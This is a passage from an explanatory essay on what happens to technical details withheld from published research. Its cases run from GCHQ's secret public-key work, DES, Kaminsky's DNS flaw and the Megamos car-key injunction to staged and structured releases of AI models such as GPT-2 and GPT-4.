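# What happens to technical details deliberately left out of published papers

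## What authors leave out, and what can happen to it

Researchers sometimes announce a result but withhold the details others would need to repeat it. In March 2026, for example, a Google team reported a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin using far fewer resources than earlier methods. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained that the team would not share its circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run. Instead, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim without seeing the withheld details. About two months later an outsider, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, described his own circuits, which need nearly the same resources.

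Withholding means announcing a result while deliberately leaving out details needed to repeat or use it. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, computer security, virology and machine learning. People usually withhold details to keep a dangerous method from those who would misuse it or a valuable one from competitors.

### Forms of withholding

The simplest form of omission is redaction, in which authors publish a paper but remove particular passages, data or methods. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board asked for two studies of the H5N1 bird flu virus to be published with their general conclusions but without the methodological details that would let someone repeat the experiments (CIDRAP, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*). Redaction fails if readers can replace what was removed. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT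 without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but users could complete the system with substitute code they found online (Shevlane, 2022, *Structured Access*).

An embargo holds details back until a set date, usually so that somebody can install a fix first. In computer security it is part of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it and publishes the details later, by agreement or at a deadline. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Google's full paper on its circuits, that embargoes typically last a few months for software and often longer for flaws in hardware or technical standards. They cite this practice to justify withholding the circuits. The comparison is loose, because they argue that researchers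 should stop publishing the details of improved quantum attacks, and that policy has no end date.

In a staged release, developers publish weaker versions of a system first and the strongest last, watching for harm in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text. It started with the smallest model because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released four sizes of the model over nine months (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

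Other developers share on request, giving details only to eligible people who ask. Grover is a text generator that imitates fake news so that others can learn to guard against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that, for a period, researchers could get the weights of its larger versions by emailing Grover's makers. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run it. The weakness of sharing on request is that a recipient can pass the file on, and the owners cannot take it back.

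Structured access avoids that problem by letting people use a system through a controlled service without giving them a copy. Shevlane argues that this is possible because a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely. A developer who runs such a service can vet users, monitor what they do and withdraw a capability that turns out badly. Publishing a method leaves little control over how it is used, since a reader who knows enough to do good with it usually knows enough to do harm. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a service of this kind. The approach suits trained models better than laboratory protocols, because most of what a laboratory could withhold is the written method itself.

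### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Any of these forms can serve safety or profit, and often serves both. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models (quoted on downes.ca). Readers could not tell from the report which reason mattered more, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the reason was primarily competition, and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable.

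The motive for leaving details out is less clear in a more recent example. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, examine internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company guarding its lead would give that reason, but so would one afraid of a faster race towards dangerous systems.

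A laboratory's decision to withhold details does not reveal its motive. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) writes a laboratory's payoff from a release policy as π − χJ, where π is the profit from the policy, J is the harm it leads to over time, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory treats as its own loss. A laboratory with a high χ may withhold because it cares about the harm, but one with χ at zero will also withhold if secrecy is more profitable, so an outsider cannot infer χ from the decision alone.

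Procedures for deciding what to withhold can help somewhat. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts both misuse and trade secrecy as grounds for restricting material, but warns that even a documented safety exception can become "a cover for selective opacity" if no procedure settles who decides, by what criteria, and who is accountable for the decision. It proposes that a review committee with at least one member from outside the study sign a statement for each restriction. The statement would cover who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad that would be, whether redaction or vetted access would be enough instead, which level of disclosure applies, and when the signatories will review the decision. A company could fill this in insincerely, but it would still have to name a threat that other people could dispute and a date when they could ask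 about the restriction again.

### The six outcomes

Whatever the motive for withholding a detail, one of six things happens to it. In independent rediscovery, someone else finds the same thing without using the withheld work or its announcement. In reconstruction, someone else works it out with help from the announcement or the authors' other papers. Schrottenloher's circuits count as reconstruction because he had read the Google team's earlier papers and "put two and two together", as team member Gidney put it in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026).

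A leak makes the withheld material itself public without its owners' consent. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

Authors may also publish the missing detail themselves, as Grover's authors did after several months. The H5N1 authors revised their two papers, and the board reviewed them again at the end of March 2012 and recommended publication. *Nature* had printed one of them by the time CIDRAP published *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

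A withheld detail becomes obsolete when a fix, a better method or new evidence means it no longer matters. Google's circuits would have become obsolete as a threat to cryptocurrencies if every cryptocurrency had moved to post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum computers, before anyone matched the circuits. A fix does not make a detail obsolete if half the users have not installed it.

Some details are still secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that neither company would publish its methods. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so this may not be a case of independent rediscovery. No equivalent methods are public yet. Any count of details that remain secret will miss those whose existence was never announced.

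### Why rediscovery and reconstruction need separate names

Suppose a laboratory in Lisbon finds a way to forge a railway company's electronic tickets. In May it announces that forgery is possible but withholds the method. In September a team in Toronto publishes a method that works.

If the Toronto team had been working on the problem since the winter and never heard of the announcement, the method would have come out in September whatever the Lisbon team did. In that case, the announcement did no harm and gave the railway four months' warning. But suppose the Toronto team learned from the announcement that the problem had a solution, dropped another project to work on it, and then found a strong hint in a paper the Lisbon team had published the year before. Then the Lisbon team helped make the method public in September, and telling only the railway might have kept it out of print for longer.

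So the announcement can be blamed only for reconstruction, and the two cases have different policy lessons. Frequent rediscovery suggests that the knowledge was coming anyway and that withholding can delay it only so much. If reconstruction is common, authors who want to keep a secret should probably say less about it, or tell fewer people. Gidney describes how an announcement can help a rival even without a technical hint. It draws attention to the problem, which in a field as small as quantum computing could multiply the number of people working on it a hundredfold, and those people then know that there is a solution to find.

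Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones because sorting them takes evidence of what the second team had read and when it started, and often only that team can provide it. The announcement also isn't necessarily what made a reconstruction possible. Gidney thinks the key ideas behind the Google circuits were already in the team's earlier publications, and withholding details later could not make those ideas secret again.

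### Time bought

Time bought is measured from the announcement until an equivalent first becomes publicly available. If the finders announced nothing, it is measured from the discovery.

How long details stay secret can differ several-fold depending on whether the count starts at the discovery or the announcement. Gidney found his more efficient attack about a year before 1 June 2026, the day he wrote about Schrottenloher's paper, and Google announced the result on 31 March. The details therefore stayed out of public view for about twelve months after the discovery and two months after the announcement. The shorter figure measures how long they stayed secret once people knew there was something to look for. The longer one includes delay that had other causes, since Gidney says he can take months to write up a result anyway. Sometimes outsiders cannot calculate the longer figure, because Anthropic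 and OpenAI, for example, date their cryptographic findings only to "recent months" and have not disclosed the exact discovery timelines.

Both measurements end when an equivalent becomes public. A spy agency that worked out the method in private would have no reason to announce it, so the measured delay is only an upper limit on the protection against a capable adversary that keeps its work secret. The real protection may have been much shorter.

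How long a detail stays secret also means little unless one knows who was kept from using it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Withholding can hold these people back, but it does much less against experts who can discover the knowledge themselves, and it makes no difference to people who could not have used it.

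Withholding can also delay defenders more than well-resourced adversaries. In Commey's model of AI release, well-resourced adversaries and scattered defenders each obtain a substitute for a withheld model after a random delay. The baseline delays, which are assumed rather than measured, average 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 for the defenders. After one year, an adversary therefore has a 61 per cent chance of holding an equivalent model, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Casual misusers have almost no other way to get one and remain shut out for much longer, which may be enough to justify withholding. Commey does not conclude that release is better.

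A head start protects people only if defenders finish installing their protection before the adversary gets a substitute and before the owners publish. Commey treats the waiting times as random, with constant rates μ for the defenders' installation and λ for the adversary's search. If the owners publish after a time τ, the chance of a useful head start is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)). If defenders need six months on average, the adversary searches at the baseline rate, and the owners publish after six months, the chance is about 52 per cent. If the owners never publish, it rises only to 68 per cent, because the adversary keeps searching.

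How much it helps to withhold details depends on whether a fix exists and how fast it spreads. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, which a researcher published in 2003. He knew of no simple, fully effective remedy short of replacing the system, so a delay of a few months would have done little for those buildings. Google's two months also look short next to its own target of 2029 for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government of their findings before the public and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But the details they are withholding also affect everyone else who relies on the weakened cryptography, and most of those users have not yet set a date for moving.

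## Cryptography kept secret by governments and companies, 1969 to 1997

Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on cryptography and rarely announced it. Outsiders can therefore work out how long such a secret lasted only if the agency opens its files. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), which intercepts foreign communications and protects British ones, opened a few of its files in December 1997. According to those files, three of its staff worked out public-key encryption, which secure internet connections now depend on, before the American academics who became famous for it.

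### Public-key encryption

With an ordinary cipher, sender and recipient need the same secret key, so they have to meet or trust a courier before they exchange messages. Public-key encryption removes that step. Each recipient makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Working out the private key from the published one would take an impractical amount of computing.

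James Ellis came to the idea of encryption without a shared secret key at GCHQ in the late 1960s, when the armed forces were struggling to manage vast quantities of secret keys. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he thought this was impossible until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In its scheme, the person receiving the call adds noise to the line and subtracts it at his own end, so an eavesdropper hears only the masked speech even though nobody has exchanged a key. Ellis then proved that written messages could be protected on the same principle. His proof, which he wrote up internally in January 1970, relied on look-up tables far too big to build, so it showed that a method could exist but didn't provide a practical one.

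*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973) describes a method of encryption that Clifford Cocks devised in the year he joined GCHQ from Cambridge. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M, raises it to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover M, but an eavesdropper has only N and would have to find its factors. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described almost the same method, known as RSA after their initials, in 1977. RSA lets users choose the exponent, whereas Cocks always used N. Ellis considered this difference superficial.

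In January 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed a method in which the message passes between sender and receiver three times. He later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a key. Both people start from a public number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with the key xᵃᵇ. They do the arithmetic in a finite number system, where nobody knows an efficient way to calculate a from xᵃ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published this scheme in November 1976. They had suggested the general idea of public-key cryptography in a conference paper that June.

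| Discovery | GCHQ report | Public equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method based on factoring (RSA) | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Method based on powers, three messages | 21 January 1974 | November 1976 (two-message version) | 2 years 10 months |
| Key agreement, two messages | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

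The RSA gap is measured to an MIT memo. Measured to the journal article, which came out in February 1978, it would be just over four years. The key-agreement dates are less certain. A New York Times article reprinted in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) credits Williamson with a scheme very like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974, but Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, gave only the three-message version. The simpler scheme, which resembles Diffie and Hellman's, is in Williamson (1976), *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of it long before writing it up, so the key-agreement gap was probably between three months and two years and ten months.

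All the GCHQ dates come from GCHQ itself. When Campbell looked into the release in 1999 for *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, the agency had posted web versions of the papers but would not supply copies of the originals. A historian of mathematics he interviewed called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", although Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim. In *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), GCHQ's director, Hannigan, announced the publication of facsimiles of Ellis's two papers from 1970, so the earliest date now has better support.

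The outside work looks like independent rediscovery. Hannigan himself described it as independent, and the American academics had no announcement to react to. Ralph Merkle, then a student in Berkeley, was also working on the problem and had devised a different public-key system by the time he drafted *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (1974). An editor rejected the paper in October 1975 on the advice of "an experienced cryptography expert" (Graham, 1975), and the journal didn't print it until April 1978. Diffie recalled telling a mutual acquaintance that what Merkle wanted couldn't be done, and then going back to think about it.

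According to its declassified internal history, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, missed a chance to intervene when it reviewed Rivest's application for government research money. The application was worded so generally that nobody spotted the threat. According to the same history, the secret community had discovered RSA "five years earlier", which is too early for Cocks's note. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also claimed in a speech that the agency had found public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell found no evidence to verify that.

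Ellis defended the secrecy, arguing that cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it. Yet GCHQ made little use of its discoveries. By 1976 Williamson had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that his method was secure, and he estimated that one exchange would take about five minutes on a minicomputer. Campbell argues that an academic with the same doubts could have consulted experts anywhere in the world. Cost must have mattered too, since Hannigan says that processing was too expensive for early development. But the academics saw uses that GCHQ had missed. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British team never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

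Others on GCHQ's own side also did not have the idea. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American*, and that by 1986 equipment using RSA was monitoring a Soviet nuclear test site. The academics and their universities also got the patents. MIT received roughly $10 million from the company that licensed RSA, some of it through the rising value of the company's shares, while Diffie put his royalties at about $10,000. GCHQ might not have earned much by publishing first, because Britain, according to Williamson, did not then allow patents on mathematical equations.

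GCHQ did not publish its own account until two decades after the methods became public. Ellis wrote the account in 1987, and the agency gave it a low classification and filed it. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997) quotes an introduction in which GCHQ explained that it had seen no urgency to publish until Cocks was due to present new work at a public conference. Ellis died shortly before GCHQ released the account.

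### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The government published the entire cipher but not the reasons for its design, which would have revealed a technique called differential cryptanalysis. In this technique, an attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. Some differences in the output appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

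Coppersmith, a member of IBM's DES team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. The defence relied mainly on the S-boxes, eight small tables that replace one group of bits with another. Under one of IBM's rules, no more than eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference could produce the same difference in the output. An attacker's prediction for any one table would therefore be right at most a quarter of the time, and the attack needed many such predictions to be right at once.

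Coppersmith's figures show roughly how well this worked. An attacker's best pattern has a 35 in 8,192 chance of surviving two rounds of scrambling. It has to survive twelve of the cipher's sixteen rounds, and the chance of that is (35/8,192)⁶, or about one in 160 trillion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the attack in the open literature, also estimated that it would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. That is fewer than the 72,000 trillion possible keys, but the attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt every message, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

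Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the NSA, "it was decided" that disclosure would reveal the technique and reduce the United States' lead over other countries. He does not say who proposed the silence, though popular accounts say IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request.

The technique stayed secret for about 16 years. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference without explaining how it worked, so he and Biham, who had rediscovered the technique, briefly withheld it too. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on FEAL. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and they extended the attack to the full sixteen rounds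 in 1992. IBM published its account in May 1994, about 20 years after the discovery.

Many people took the silence as a sign that DES contained a trap door that let the NSA read messages. They were wrong about the S-boxes, which the agency had helped to strengthen. But the NSA's internal history confirms that the agency also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so going from 64 bits to 56 made that search 256 times easier.

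DES protected its users against differential cryptanalysis whether or not they understood the defense, but secrecy left designers elsewhere without that help. NTT published its cipher FEAL more than a decade after IBM had learned to defend against the attack, and outsiders broke successive versions of the cipher.

### The NSA's attempt at review before publication

Once academics were publishing on cryptography, the NSA could no longer protect its lead by keeping its own staff quiet. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules unless the government approved them first. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports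 that the IEEE went ahead, with faculty advisers presenting some students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action. Inman, who had just become the NSA's director, denied that the agency was behind the letter. According to the NSA's internal history, Meyer acted alone, but the agency was already considering the use of export rules.

The National Security Agency failed to make secrecy compulsory. Its lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. The bill included prison terms for offenders, but Congress never seriously considered it. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret. It withdrew the order within a few months, after public protests.

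Inman turned to persuasion instead. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency could propose changes, deletions or delays. An author who objected could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

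About 46 papers had gone through the process when Wallerstein wrote in 1982. The NSA raised security concerns about two of them, and the parties resolved both cases. This was a light burden on authors, but it is weak evidence that the scheme protected much, because anyone with a paper the NSA would dislike could choose not to submit it. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) judged that the scheme had failed and proposed a limited review system set up by law. The scheme also came late for the NSA, because RSA had already been public for four years when the group made its recommendation.

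Cryptography was unusually well suited to a voluntary system. The field then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also understood the subject. For these reasons, Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could copy the arrangement.

### Two leaks

In 1989 a reader distributed a paper that Xerox had been willing to hold back under the voluntary system. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written the paper, which was about fast encryption in software. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), Xerox said it had shown the paper to the government while seeking an export licence, and that the NSA had asked it not to publish. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper, and that it approved about 93 per cent of the papers people submitted.

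Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues, one of whom passed one to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) wrote on 13 July that Merkle had phoned him that day to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper. Gilmore posted it, and it reached more than 8,000 computer sites. He claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop doing business with Xerox, which Xerox denied. Merkle sent the sites a note disagreeing with what Gilmore had done. The paper discussed the design of S-boxes, which IBM was still keeping quiet about.

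Rivest designed the RC4 cipher in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which kept it as a trade secret. A patent would have required publication, and according to the mailing-list message *RC4* (1994), the company's president called choosing secrecy instead a "business decision". DDJ (1994), a programmers' magazine, reported that anyone who signed a non-disclosure agreement could see the code, and that Microsoft, Apple, Lotus and Novell shipped products containing it in machine-readable form.

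Somebody anonymously posted source code matching RC4 around 10 September 1994, going by a repost from Sterndark (1994), *RC4 Source Code*. Customers had relied on the cipher for seven years, although most independent experts could not examine it. Programmers confirmed that the posted code worked with genuine RC4. A licensee may have leaked it, or a skilled programmer may have reconstructed it from the shipped software. In King (1994), *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, RSA Data Security and outside experts said that existing networks were still safe. A little over a year later, Andrew Roos reported a weakness in the cipher. OpenSSLWiki's *RC4* connects that weakness to the later failure of WEP, an early security standard for wireless networks.

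### Why some secrets lasted longer

How long the secrets lasted depended heavily on who held copies. GCHQ and IBM confined theirs to staff, and outsiders had to rediscover them. Merkle's paper and RC4 became public without being reinvented. Several reviewers had copies of Merkle's paper, and at least one of them objected to the restriction. RSA Data Security had put RC4 into software that anyone could buy.

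The number of outside researchers also helps explain how long rediscovery took, but less than one might expect. Very few outsiders worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, when many of Hellman's colleagues regarded it as "born classified". Yet they found public-key encryption in about six years, while differential cryptanalysis took 16 years even though the field was growing. A plausible reason is that anyone thinking about private communication between strangers ran into the problem of sharing keys, whereas few people had reason to develop a general attack on ciphers until there were more public ciphers to attack.

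Outsiders also did not need to know that a secret existed to rediscover it. Diffie and Merkle discovered public-key encryption without being told that it was possible. People who studied DES knew that IBM was withholding its design rules, and Hellman and several colleagues worked out some of them in 1976. But the critics were looking for a deliberate weakness, and the secret was a defence against an attack they had never heard of. Gidney argues that announcing a solution helps rivals because they learn that one exists. That argument therefore depends on whether they know which problem it solves.

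The governments' gains from secrecy are harder to trace than the losses. The NSA feared that open research would prompt other countries to buy better ciphers, so each year of secrecy may have preserved some of its access to foreign messages, but the agency has not published figures that would show how much. Those who lost out include the GCHQ staff who watched others take the credit and the arms-control engineers who had to wait for a magazine article.

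## Security flaws announced before their details, 2008 to 2018

GCHQ and IBM could stay silent for years because nobody outside had to act on their discoveries. But someone who finds a flaw in widely used software needs the maker to write a correction, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software to install it. Users who hear nothing have no reason to hurry, but if the finder publishes everything immediately, attackers can use the flaw before a patch exists.

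The usual compromise is an embargo, in which the makers release the patch with a short announcement and the finder publishes the details later.

But the announcement and the patch both give hints about the flaw. The announcement tells everybody which product is affected and how serious the flaw is. As Gidney argues about quantum computing, people search harder once they know there is something to find, and the same applies here. The patch reveals more, because anyone can compare the software before and after and see what changed. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes this as a common way for attackers to find security holes. Users therefore start installing the patch at about the same time as attackers start looking for the flaw, and the embargo succeeds if most users install it before attackers find the flaw.

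### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numeric addresses of the computers that host them. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in its design that would let attackers send people to fake websites or divert their email. He phoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation supplied the most widely used DNS software, and in March engineers from several companies met in secret at Microsoft's campus. Some had flown in without knowing what the bug was. According to MIT Technology Review, they chose a stopgap that would prevent most attacks and hide exactly what the flaw was. They agreed to release their patches on the same day, so that none would give attackers a clue while other companies' software was still unprotected.

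On 8 July, Kaminsky and more than 80 technology companies announced the flaw and urged people to install the patches, as Claburn reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (2008). Kaminsky said he would explain the details on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then.

Withholding the details made it harder to persuade the people who run DNS servers to install the patch. They have to weigh the danger of a flaw against the disruption of fixing it, and this patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls. Many complained that they could not judge the danger without the details. Some well-known researchers suspected Kaminsky of trying to attract an audience for his talk. He convinced two of them, Dino Dai Zovi and Thomas Ptacek, in a private call. Ptacek then drafted a blog post explaining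 the flaw for his company, Matasano Security, to publish in August.

On 21 July a German researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess in *DNS Speculation* (2008). He wrote that he had done almost no work on such systems and had spent a few minutes every other evening or so with a beginners' text. He thought his guess was "almost certainly wrong", but it was close. Matasano's finished post went online the same day, apparently by mistake, and corrected some of his details. The company soon took it down, but copies had already spread. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, argued that Ptacek's apology made things worse because attackers could now tell which of the many guesses in circulation was right.

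The details therefore became public after 13 days instead of the planned 29, through a reconstruction that a leak confirmed and completed within a day. Claburn reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had privately found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement, which did not become known until Kaminsky's talk. In the slides for a later version of that talk, *Black Ops 2008* (2008), Kaminsky wrote that the idea of a bug nobody can reverse-engineer was "officially discredited", and added "I tried".

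Flake objected to the request for silence, not to withholding the details. He argued that if an average person with some background in security would need N days to work out the flaw, a bright criminal with money at stake would need a quarter of that. If N is four, users have one day, but they believe they have a month because nobody is guessing in public. De Boer's 51 hours suggests that Flake was right to suspect a small N. But public guessing also gives the answer to people who could not have worked it out themselves, which Flake did not take into account. Within days of the leak, Metasploit, a project that builds sample attacks for testing, had released two that used the flaw. Soon afterwards somebody altered an AT&T server so that it showed users a fake Google page full of advertisements.

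How much the 13 days helped depends on how many servers had been patched by the end of them. Kaminsky offered a test on his website, and Claburn gives the share of tested servers that failed. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl, 2008) tracked Austria's busy servers, whether or not their operators had asked for a test. The last figure comes from a survey reported in *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* (Prince, 2008).

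| Date in 2008 | Servers measured | Share without the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Tested on Kaminsky's website | 85% |
| 21 July (leak) | Busy servers in Austria | 66% |
| 25 July | Tested on Kaminsky's website | just over 50% |
| 27 July | Busy servers in Austria | 62% |
| Early August | All name servers, as given by Kaminsky | 30–40% |
| November | Annual survey of DNS servers | about 25% |

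These samples differ too much to form one trend. People who visited Kaminsky's website were already worried about the flaw, so they probably patched sooner than most. Still, more than half of all servers were probably exposed when the details came out.

Counting servers overstates the problem, because a few large ones answer most requests. Weighted by requests, the unpatched share in Austria was 50 per cent at the time of the leak and 42 per cent six days later. By early August, according to MIT Technology Review, internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers. Of the 500 largest American companies, 70 per cent had patched, another 15 per cent had tried and run into problems, and the rest had done nothing.

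The Austrian figures show little sign that the leak sped up patching. About 15 per cent of busy servers received the patch in the 13 days before the leak and another 5 per cent in the six days after, a slightly slower pace. But Lendl counted a server as patched only after good results on more than one day, so the count misses some of the patching done in the last few days.

The embargo partly succeeded. Attackers who couldn't work out the flaw themselves had to wait 13 days for the details, and a large minority of servers were patched in that time. Skilled attackers may have had the flaw from about 10 July. Metzger (2008), in *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, was not surprised by the leak, since what one person can figure out others can too, but thought the extra weeks were good to have. Kaminsky believed there had been many more attacks than were reported, because victims tend to keep quiet.

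### The forged certificate and Flame

Secure websites prove their identity with digital certificates. Browsers accept a certificate if a trusted company, called a certification authority, has signed it. On 30 December 2008 seven researchers told a conference in Berlin that they had forged a certificate that would let them impersonate any secure website. They could do this because some authorities still signed certificates using MD5, an algorithm that cryptographers had known to be broken since 2004.

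In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues explained their general approach but left out the critical details of their method and the software. They had published the basic principles in May 2007, so the withheld details were improvements that made the attack practical. They promised to hold these back only "for the time being". Anyone could download the forged certificate and check that it was real. A thief could not use it, because the team kept its private key and had set the certificate to expire in August 2004.

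This fix required action from far fewer people than the DNS patch. Ordinary website owners had nothing to do. Only the certificate authorities that still used MD5 had to stop using it, and Verisign, which owned the brand the team had used, stopped issuing that brand's certificates with MD5 almost at once. The fix had already made the withheld details obsolete for most purposes when the researchers released their paper on 11 March 2009, 71 days after the announcement, and their code in June.

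It had not made them obsolete everywhere. In May 2012 security companies announced that they had discovered Flame, an espionage program aimed at the Middle East. Flame could pass itself off as a Windows security update because its makers had forged a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Marc Stevens, one of the seven, first assumed that they had used his team's published code. According to his institute, CWI in Amsterdam, he then examined the forgery with a tool he had built to detect such attacks and found a variant that nobody had described in public. *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware* (2016) also treats the variant as different from published attacks.

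Flame's makers apparently ran their attack in February 2010, eight months after the code became public. Stevens thought it reasonable to assume that they had begun developing the attack before June 2009. This is plausible, since a team starting later could have saved a lot of work by using the public code. In December 2008, he and his colleagues had written that others might in theory already have similar skills, although they had seen no sign of it.

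Flame is only partly a case of independent rediscovery. Its makers could have read the 2007 paper, and outsiders don't know whether they started before or after the Berlin talk. The 71 days of withholding did not delay them much in either case, because they built their own method. They succeeded because Microsoft, which had told certification authorities to stop using MD5 from January 2009, had overlooked one of its own licensing services.

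### The Megamos car key

Megamos Crypto is a system built into a chip in car keys that stops the engine from starting unless the right chip is nearby. Verdult, Garcia and Ege, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Birmingham, found weaknesses in the system that might let thieves get around it. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, their paper, lists Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo among the makes that used it.

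The team had followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. It told the chip's manufacturer about the flaw in November 2012, nine months before it was due to present the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. According to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*, Volkswagen heard from the researchers only in May 2013, which may help explain why the company went to court. Volkswagen argued that publication would help thieves steal millions of its cars. On 25 June the High Court in London issued an interim injunction. According to Communications of the ACM, the judge recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

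The University of Birmingham told Satter (2013, *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*) that it was disappointed but would "defer publication". Roel Verdult and his colleagues withdrew the paper, and Verdult gave a talk in Washington that left out its technical core. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the final text, a short code computed from the file. The code revealed nothing about the contents but would let them prove later that they had written the paper by 2013.

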